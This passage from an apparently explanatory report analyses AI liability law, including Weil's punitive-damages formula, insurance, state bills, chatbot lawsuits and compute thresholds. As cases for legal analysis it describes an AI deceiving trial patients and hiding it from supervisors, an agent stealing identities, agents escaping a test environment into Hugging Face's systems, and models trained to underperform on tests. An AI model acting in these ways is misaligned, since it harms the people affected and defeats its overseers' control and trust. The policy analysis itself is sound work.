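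Nobody could sue after human extinction, and lawsuits could not fully compensate the victims of much smaller disasters either. As Weil understands it, liability insurance is available only up to about $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at the roughly $10 million regulators assign to each. Beyond that, the company would go bankrupt and most victims would collect little.

The law on damages for death widens the gap. In almost every state, relatives can sue for the income and care they have lost, and the estate can sue for suffering before death, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. Read literally, this rule would allow no damages if everyone on Earth died quickly and painlessly. Weil doubts that a court would go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

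Even if a company could afford to compensate the victims of a disaster, they would still have to prove negligence. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, writing for Lawfare in 2024, pointed out that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. Weil answers that plaintiffs will struggle to name the precaution that would have prevented the harm, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Courts also ask narrow questions about negligence. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to check likewise whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the model.

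### Weil's proposal

Weil had followed the debate about AI risk for more than a decade through effective altruism and the related rationalist community, but thought it was a problem for engineers. He began to reconsider in the early 2020s, and in the summer of 2023 he joined a research fellowship on AI risk as its only lawyer. So Open Philanthropy's small grant probably supported work he already wanted to do. That work led to an 80-page article, Weil (2024), *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the Oregon Law Review is due to publish in 2027 under a new title.

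Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, if the systems' abilities are unpredictable and their goals uncontrollable. Strict liability would then apply, and plaintiffs would no longer have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Courts could make this change without new legislation, but Weil thinks judges are currently unlikely to see any software as abnormally dangerous.

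Strict liability alone does not address disasters whose damages would be more than a company could pay. Weil would therefore use punitive damages to charge companies for the risk of such disasters before they happen. When a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the company would pay for both the injuries and the larger risk it took. Courts would no longer have to find malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages.

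He would also require companies to buy liability insurance before training or deploying an advanced system, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A company could not proceed unless it found affordable coverage or raised enough capital to insure itself. An executive who does not believe in the risk would then have to satisfy a more cautious party. Only a legislature could impose this requirement.

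Weil once advocated a carbon tax, but he thinks a tax is a poor fit for AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. With AI, he argues, investigators can often trace an injury to one system, but there is no unit like the ton for measuring the danger beforehand. Liability also lets the companies choose their precautions, and they know more about their models than Congress does.

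### The formula and an example

Weil sets out his calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, judged when the company trained or deployed the system.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- C_T is all the compensable harm that the company could expect the system to cause.
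- E_P is an elasticity. If precautions that halve the expected harm to this plaintiff also halve the risk of an uninsurable disaster, it is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
- E_A is the average elasticity for all the compensable harm.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, so N, the expected harm from that risk, is $2 billion. Each patient suffered 1 percent of the actual harm, and the elasticities are equal, so each receives 1 percent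 of N, or $20 million, in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

Suppose instead that the system deceived only 50 of the patients and harmed the other 50 by miscalculating their doses. Preventing deception would reduce the risk of catastrophe a good deal (an elasticity of 1), and preventing arithmetic mistakes only a little (0.2). With an average elasticity of 0.6, each deceived patient now receives about $33.3 million and each of the others about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the company saves more by working on deception than on arithmetic, which is the incentive Weil wants.

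Weil defines C_T as the harm a company could expect in advance, but suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did. The two are equal only if the accident was certain to happen. If its chance was 10 percent, the company faced a 10 percent chance of a $2 billion award. That is an expected cost of $200 million, a tenth of the risk it imposed on everyone else. Using the expected harm of $1 million for C_T corrects this, but raises each patient's award tenfold and the total to $20 billion. The less likely the warning accident, the larger the award has to be, until the company can't pay that either.

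The award depends just as much on the dollar value placed on extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction adds $80 billion to the award if extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, but only $600 million at the $600 trillion that Phillips-Robins quoted.

### Punitive damages and the Constitution

The Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be valid. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. A court that stopped at nine to one would award $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 percent of the risk. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, a group that includes nearly everyone the catastrophe would have killed.

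Weil's strongest precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much more harm. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and Weil wants punitive damages against companies that may not have been careless.

Weil concedes that courts are unlikely to change the doctrine themselves. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued similarly for basing punitive damages on deterrence decades ago, and courts did not follow them. A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks a clear statute might also answer the constitutional objection, because companies would know in advance what they might owe. That may answer the complaint about fair warning, but it is less clear that it answers the objection to the ratio of punitive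 to compensatory damages. Diverting part of the award to an AI safety fund, as he suggests, would at least make it look less like a windfall for a patient who lost $100,000.

### Causes and tiny probabilities in court

Even under strict liability, plaintiffs have to prove that the system caused their injury and that the injury was of a foreseeable kind. AI executives discuss the danger of misaligned systems in public, so a court could easily find that harm from misalignment was foreseeable. If the court instead asked whether anyone foresaw that this system would deceive these patients, the claim might fail. Weil wants judges to take the broader view, but there is no single rule for them to change, so the results would probably vary from court to court.

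Estimating N is harder. Weil suggests that experts list the ways in which a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test how likely the system is to have the necessary abilities and, if it has them, how likely it is to use them that way. If those chances are 10 percent and 0.1 percent, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, that route adds $100 million to N. The total is a minimum because it leaves out the routes nobody thought of. Jurors would also have to judge the risk as it looked before the accident, while knowing that the accident happened.

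Weil replies that juries don't need to be accurate, because companies respond to the damages they expect, and errors matter little if they are as often too high as too low. This is correct in principle, but nobody can check whether the errors balance until the catastrophe being estimated has happened. With only a handful of cases, they might not balance. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a stricter method, in which a fixed formula increases damages for each item on a list of warning signs that an accident matches. Weil finds the formula's weights arbitrary and doubts that the items have yes-or-no answers.

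Weil argues more persuasively that regulators have to estimate the same risks earlier, before any system has failed. But a regulator can require a cheap safety test without deciding whether the chance of disaster is 0.2 or 0.002 percent. A jury using Weil's formula would award $2 billion in damages at the higher probability and $20 million at the lower one.

### Companies that can't pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as feasible for insurers to cover, twice Weil's figure. Weil would start with a low limit and raise it for any company that bought more coverage. Harm above the limit would go into the punitive calculation, but that calculation can produce an award above the limit, as the clinical trial shows.

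Another proposal, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), is to make AI developers alone strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, as nuclear operators are. The cap makes the risk insurable, and the paper argues that it weakens deterrence only slightly because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear as much of the extreme risk as possible.

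*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure the largest risks and charge developers premiums based on how dangerous their systems are. It criticizes Weil's punitive damages for leaving companies unsure which risks to reduce, and questions whether courts could easily find smaller accidents that correlate with the large risk. A premium has the clear advantage that the company pays before anything goes wrong. But officials would have to set the price, and companies would lobby for a low one.

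### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil's punitive damages depend on smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits. If the most dangerous systems behave well until they can do irreversible harm, there may be no plaintiff until it is too late. Companies might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil accepts both points but replies that a company only has to expect that a smaller accident will probably come first, and that the elasticities reduce the reward for preventing the wrong accidents. He agrees that other policies may be necessary if companies are confident that no such accident will come first.

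In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which suggests that some warnings will come. If Hugging Face sued under Weil's rules, its own losses might be modest, and most of the trial would concern what else the agents could have done. Still, one incident doesn't show that the worst failures would also come with a warning. Chen et al. give another reason for caution. In their economic model, making companies pay more than the actual harm of ordinary accidents can improve welfare, but it can't produce the right amount of research on extreme risks, and regulations that limit those risks can do better.

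### Open models

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can modify and run the model, and the company can't undo the release. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its open models. But rival companies could also learn from the open model, which could speed up competition and lead OpenAI to rush to release something dangerous. No court would hold Meta liable for that, so Weil suggests that open releases may need direct regulation.

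Compulsory insurance could have a larger effect than either. An insurer can't easily price coverage for a model that the insured developer can neither monitor nor withdraw, so it might refuse to cover the most capable open models. Supporters of open models would consider this a serious drawback, and it would mostly affect developers within reach of American courts. Weil would like a treaty under which the United States and China enforce each other's tort judgments, but doubts that it is feasible.

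### A defense of negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, one of the three writers Weil answered in 2024, has since written the fullest case against strict liability, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that negligence should remain the main rule, partly because it takes better account of benefits to other people. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its model does but earns only part of the value it creates, since much of the value of a new medicine, for example, goes to patients. The developer may therefore hold back a model that would help society on balance. Weil would solve this with subsidies for the beneficial work, but officials would have to identify that work in advance, and Weil himself doubts that they know enough to choose safety rules.

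Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law. When a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, the plaintiff could go to the jury without further proof of carelessness. This would close much of the gap that worries Weil, although the jury could still find that the company had been careful enough.

Ramakrishnan's most important objection applies to any form of liability. Investigating a new danger creates evidence that a plaintiff can later use, so the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for dangers and disclosing them. Society depends on developers to do much of this research. Weil's formula helps by covering what a company should have known as well as what it did know, but a court will struggle to determine what an experiment that nobody ran would have found. An insurer could demand such experiments, but only before selling a policy.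 Ramakrishnan concludes that outsiders need the power to check developers' safety work before an accident.

A RAND study offers some support for his emphasis. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American experts in early 2025 to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts were doubtful about most of them, but incentives to find and disclose risks were one of the two kinds they found most promising.

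*Litigating Catastrophe*, a California Law Review note inspired partly by Toby Ord, describes a similar problem with wildfires. Foresters sometimes light small controlled fires to prevent large ones, and lawsuits over the fires that escape may discourage the practice. The note concludes that lawsuits help most when no regulator covers the risk and the defendant creates the risk rather than reducing it. AI developers both create and reduce risk, so Ramakrishnan is probably right that liability works better alongside mandatory testing than as the main tool.

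### The bills

Weil took the idea to legislators himself. He regularly advises them on AI, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by him. In Rhode Island, Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson introduced a strict liability bill in 2025, and Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) quotes him in support. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) says he helped design the bill. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and hides the theft. The user did nothing wrong, the victims can't show what the developer should have done differently, and under current law nobody may have to pay. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and neither the user nor anyone who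 had modified the system intended or could have foreseen that conduct.

Carson introduced a new version in February 2026, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. The bill, Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), gives developers a surprisingly generous defense. A developer would escape all liability, including under existing law, by showing that its system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. A company that skipped an obvious safety test could apparently use this defense to defeat an ordinary negligence claim, so the bill might leave some victims worse off.

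Alex Bores's New York State Assembly bill, the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), avoids this by limiting the defense to strict liability. The bill covers only injuries to people who were not using the model, and only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. It was back in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833*.

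The Future of Life Institute, a small donor to LPP, published a broader model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, in July 2026. The bill would classify building and releasing a frontier model as abnormally dangerous, as Weil wants. Developers would be strictly liable for harms such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. A company that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes from any use of them.

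None of these bills includes Weil's punitive damages or compulsory insurance. The omission matters most for the institute's bill, because the Future of Life Institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns of failures too large for any insurer to absorb. The bill could work well for a disaster that costs between $1 billion and perhaps $20 billion. Above that, victims would be owed more than the company has. The Rhode Island and New York bills also apply only when the user did not intend the harm, so a terrorist's victims would have to rely on other law.

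Legislators have been most willing to adopt the simplest part of the proposal, but even that has made little progress. Some are moving toward less liability instead. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes a 2026 bill that would protect developers of frontier models from such liability if they meet conditions that include a safety protocol. Insurance has attracted more interest, but Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that it probably won't work without liability, since companies that aren't liable for harm have little to insure.

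### The suits against chatbot makers

Meanwhile, people have begun to sue AI companies over injuries that have already happened. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) counts 13 new complaints against the company in one week of October 2026, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) reports on James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him.

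These plaintiffs mostly rely on familiar law, alleging negligence or a defective product, and they can often name a precaution the company should have taken, such as ending a conversation about suicide. To prove a design defect, a plaintiff generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. That is much easier when a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide than when nobody understands why a system failed.

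Some of the rulings could still help the victims of a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) notes that courts disagree about whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over her son's suicide, and declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a federal bill, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, that would create a right to bring such claims nationwide. California already bars companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

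The most useful rulings would concern causation. In the suicide and murder cases, a person's deliberate act comes between the chatbot and the injury, and courts have often held that such an act frees those who contributed earlier from liability. If courts decide that a chatbot's maker remains responsible, the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack could cite those decisions. Gates's suit is especially similar to such a case because he, like those victims, was not the user.

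But none of this requires a court to decide that building AI is abnormally dangerous, or to award damages for a disaster that did not happen. Even under Weil's formula, most chatbot suits would probably add little, because teaching a model to respond better to a suicidal teenager does not do much to prevent a pandemic. Many suits will also end in settlements, which set no precedent.

The settlements could be very large. Meta agreed to pay $16.7 billion in a social media addiction case, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), which also discusses a possible OpenAI bankruptcy. Liability on that scale would make any AI company more careful with its users. It could also use up the money and insurance that Weil's plan needs, and a company already close to bankruptcy has little more to lose from a catastrophe.

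## Computing power as a trigger for regulation

Compulsory insurance, strict liability and safety reporting for frontier models all need a rule defining which models they cover. Since 2023 lawmakers have mostly relied on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, because nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is, especially before it exists. LawAI and researchers close to it have written much of the legal analysis of that choice.

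### Why lawyers chose compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a LawAI article in a George Washington University law journal, makes the fullest case for using compute as a trigger. Developers can't train a model without compute, and those who use less of it to stay under a limit generally get a weaker model. Compute is also a number that can be compared across different chips. Because developers plan their training runs, they know beforehand whether they will cross a threshold, and a regulator could check afterwards because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies with no need for a special exemption. Researchers put the cost of developing Google's Gemini Ultra at $70 million to $290 million.

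The link between compute and capability is looser. A model's average error in predicting text falls quite smoothly as training compute grows, but its ability at a particular task can jump. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and later ones improved suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. LawAI replies that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. The jumps also support having a threshold, because if developers can't predict what a larger model will be able to do, its size alone is a reason to examine it.

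### Estimating a training run

Training compute is a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas a chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second. The standard estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

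Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11 parameters) × (1.5 × 10^13 tokens), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the European threshold of 10^25 but only about a third of the 10^26 threshold in American laws. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

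Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would need 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same data, which is below both thresholds. A law based on compute would rank this model far below the first one, even though a law based on total parameters would rank it higher.

### The thresholds so far

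President Biden set the first threshold in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies that were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was only 10^23. The department could change both thresholds. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring regular reports, which Winter and Bullock considered a very light burden. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

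| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Report training, security and test results to the government | Revoked |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025 |
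| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish safety information | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 and a compute cost above $100 million | Publish safety information | Begins January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Publish safety information and undergo independent audits | Begins January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

The three state laws also define a class of large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. There is no federal compute threshold. The Trump administration has set up a voluntary regime for frontier models by executive order, but the order lets the director of the National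 Security Agency decide the amount of compute, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The EU's threshold is lower: a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a LawAI paper, compares two other ways of keeping a threshold up to date, both of which California's legislators tried in SB 1047. The May 2024 version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any later model that could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. After companies objected, the legislature dropped the performance test and required that a model both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million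 to train.

The first version would have covered powerful models that take little compute, while the second would have exempted models that take a lot of compute but have become cheap to train. The second approach, which New York has adopted, can exempt newer models that are more capable than those it once covered. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $150 million when a law passes and half as much a few years later. The law will then no longer cover a 10^26 model, though better algorithms will probably have made such a model more capable.

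### A filter for further scrutiny

Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A rule based on compute can easily miss the risks it is meant to address, especially once companies have a reason to design around the threshold. LawAI therefore recommends using a threshold only as a first filter. When a model crosses it, a regulator should review the model and use other evidence to decide what to do next.

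In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider compute the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Hooker (2024), in an essay published by the AI company Cohere, had questioned whether compute tracks risk well enough and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that she raises some relevant problems but think she misunderstands what a threshold can and should do.

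Their reply works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. If a harmless model crosses a reporting threshold, the company loses some staff time. If crossing means that the company needs a license, the same mistake could delay a product for months, and the government might have to defend the license as a restriction on speech. A crude trigger is therefore more acceptable when the duty is light. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage, where closer scrutiny could correct the mistake. The EU's power to designate such models is the best answer in any of these laws, but it only works if somebody notices the models.

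Compute could matter in court even without a threshold. In a negligence suit of the kind Ramakrishnan prefers, a plaintiff could argue that a developer who used far more compute than anyone before should have foreseen new abilities, and therefore new ways of causing harm. LawAI suggests courts might treat compute as one factor among several.

### What the Defense Production Act allowed

In 2023, Congress had not put any agency in charge of overseeing AI models, so Biden's order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president steer industry for national defense. Section 705 allows the government to demand information from companies. The Commerce Department mostly uses it for one-time surveys of particular industries, and last surveyed AI in 1994. Biden's order instead required companies to keep reporting indefinitely.

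Biden's 2023 executive order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a LawAI memo, finds the main legal objections to this unconvincing but calls it an unusually aggressive peacetime use of the section. The first President Bush had complained in 1992 that even ordinary peacetime surveys intruded on American businesses. An analysis in Lawfare argues that Congress meant this part of the Act to have only a marginal role. No company sued before Trump revoked the order, so no court ruled on whether the requirement was lawful.

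The Defense Production Act is a much weaker basis for restricting models. Title I lets the president put government contracts ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials. In theory, a president could allocate AI chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, which would amount to a license. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the priority power to increase production of masks and ventilators, never to stop anyone from making something. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, add that model weights can hardly count as a scarce material, since anyone who has them can copy them. They conclude that a licensing system based on the Act would run too high a risk of losing in court, which seems right.

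Arbel and his colleagues asked in their 2024 agenda whether AI companies may agree to pause development. Section 708, a less noticed part of the Act, bears on this question. It lets competitors make voluntary agreements for national defense, with the president's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over actions taken to carry out those agreements. The LawAI memo mentions agreements to pause, or to limit how fast training runs grow, as possible uses. A pause under Section 708 would not require a new statute, but it would require a president who wanted one and companies willing to join.

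Section 708 is also more durable than the reporting power. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has lately done so for short periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) describes an extension of only four months and lists section 708 among the provisions that do not expire. The next deadline was September 30, 2026. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 would extend the Act to 2031 but limit the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In October the Trump administration was again turning to the Act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

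### Courts and new agency rules

A federal agency that wanted to license frontier models under another existing statute would face the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources, relying on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court held that such a large change to the energy market needed clear authorization from Congress. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to licensing AI. They find no agency with clear authority over the development of models, as opposed to particular uses such as medical devices.

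Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock 2024) illustrates the change with a dispute over motors. Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors," and the department included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today the court would decide for itself which reading was best.

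Suppose Congress passed a law like the May 2024 version of SB 1047, and in 2028 an agency announced that a model trained with 10^25 operations could now match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. A developer could ask a judge to reject the new threshold unless the statute had directed the agency to set it.

Congress can largely avoid the problem by expressly giving an agency discretion to define "frontier model." A judge would then ask only whether the agency had stayed within that discretion. But an agency with power only to adjust the compute figure could not switch to a capability test if compute stopped being informative. If Congress gave it very broad power, a skeptical court might still find that a later extension of the rules was a major question that Congress had not clearly addressed. These risks complicate Winter and Bullock's plan to have agencies rather than legislatures define the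 covered models, but they do not rule it out.

Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* predicts a smaller effect than many forecasts do, partly because the Supreme Court had not used *Chevron* to decide a case since 2016. But lower courts, which decide most challenges to agency rules, had kept using the doctrine. State agencies that apply state statutes are outside both federal doctrines, which is another reason the states have acted first.

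Even an agency with clear authority may be too slow. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can then take another 90 days to review the final version. Together, these steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs would use two and a half times as much compute after eight months. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or waiving some of the steps, and agencies can sometimes skip public comment for good cause.

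American regulators already had trouble with a computing threshold in the 1990s, when export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration had to keep raising it. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

### Better algorithms and computation after training

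A fixed threshold becomes less accurate in two ways. First, it covers more models as developers spend more. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Second, better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute. LawAI cites an estimate that these improvements have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 over three years, so a developer could now match a 10^26 model of 2023 with about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold.

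As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with less computing power, so it can fall below a legal threshold. This is acceptable if legislators only want to watch models whose abilities nobody yet understands. But if they are worried about a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, the model is as dangerous as before and more people can afford to train it. Some researchers would adjust thresholds for better algorithms, as economists adjust prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment, which would depend on the task used to measure progress.

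Developers can also improve a model a great deal after its main training run, for instance by training it further on selected tasks or teaching it to use tools. LawAI cites estimates that current methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The EU and SB 53 both count this later training toward their thresholds, but many of these methods use too little compute to change the total much. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could improve as much as if its training compute had increased fivefold, while the compute actually used stayed far below 10^26 operations. A legislature could allow for this by choosing a lower threshold, but the law would then cover more harmless models.

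A training compute threshold can't include the compute that a model later uses to answer questions. Users can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer, or by asking the same question many times and keeping the best answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes that larger initial training runs are the main source of progress, and that recent developments have undermined this assumption. The criticism is serious, but training compute still has some use as a trigger. The companies with the largest models also use extra compute to improve answers, so their models are likely to remain among the most capable.

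### Distillation and small models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can inherit much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's total, and this rule may cover a company that distills its own model. The rule is much harder to apply to a company that collects answers from a competitor's public chatbot, because the competitor trained the large model.

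Regulators may not know that a model is close to a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on the figures companies report, with no independent technical way to check them or to detect a training run that a company has split up or left out. Even companies that report honestly can reach different totals. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) finds only two sets of public guidelines on what to count, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

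Specialized models are a clearer gap in compute thresholds. When researchers changed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, from avoiding toxic molecules to finding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical warfare agents. Biden's lower threshold for biological models was meant to address this kind of risk, but it is hard to verify what data a company used to train a model, or to decide how much biological data makes it a biological model. Some dangerous tools may need so little compute that any threshold low enough to catch them would also cover much ordinary science.

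Developers can also combine models. JD Supra's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which six openly available models, each trained with less than 10^26 operations, together beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow ordinary instructions. The result is therefore only weak evidence that small models together could match a frontier model at dangerous tasks. It is unclear whether a regulator should add up the models' training compute.

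### Company size, novelty and tested capability

One alternative is to regulate companies rather than models. A law could cover every developer above a certain level of revenue or spending on AI research, whatever methods it used. This would avoid many of the problems with distillation and later training, because the law would cover the company either way. Regulators could also easily check from financial accounts whether a company was covered. But the law would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Revenue is a particularly poor measure for a new company, which can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything, so spending would be better. LawAI told California's advisers in 2025 that it preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds for developers. The three states have since chosen such a combination.

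Regulation could also target models that are unfamiliar. US law already treats chemicals this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and a manufacturer needs permission to make anything that is not on it. A model would likewise leave the frontier category once regulators understood it. Unfamiliarity is closer than compute to the reason for worrying about frontier models, but someone would still have to decide which models are new in a way that matters, probably by looking at their compute or test results.

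Testing for dangerous capabilities comes closest to measuring the risk itself, but it also has the most practical problems. Benchmark questions can leak into the training data, and a developer might train a model to do badly on a test that would bring it under regulation. Showing that a model has an ability is far easier than showing that it lacks one. There is also no standard method, so two competent evaluators may disagree about whether the same model meets the threshold for regulation.

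Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a two-stage system in which compute determines which models need testing and the test results determine which rules apply. This is the most convincing of the proposals, as long as regulators can also adjust the threshold quickly and test suspicious models that fall below it. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation notes.

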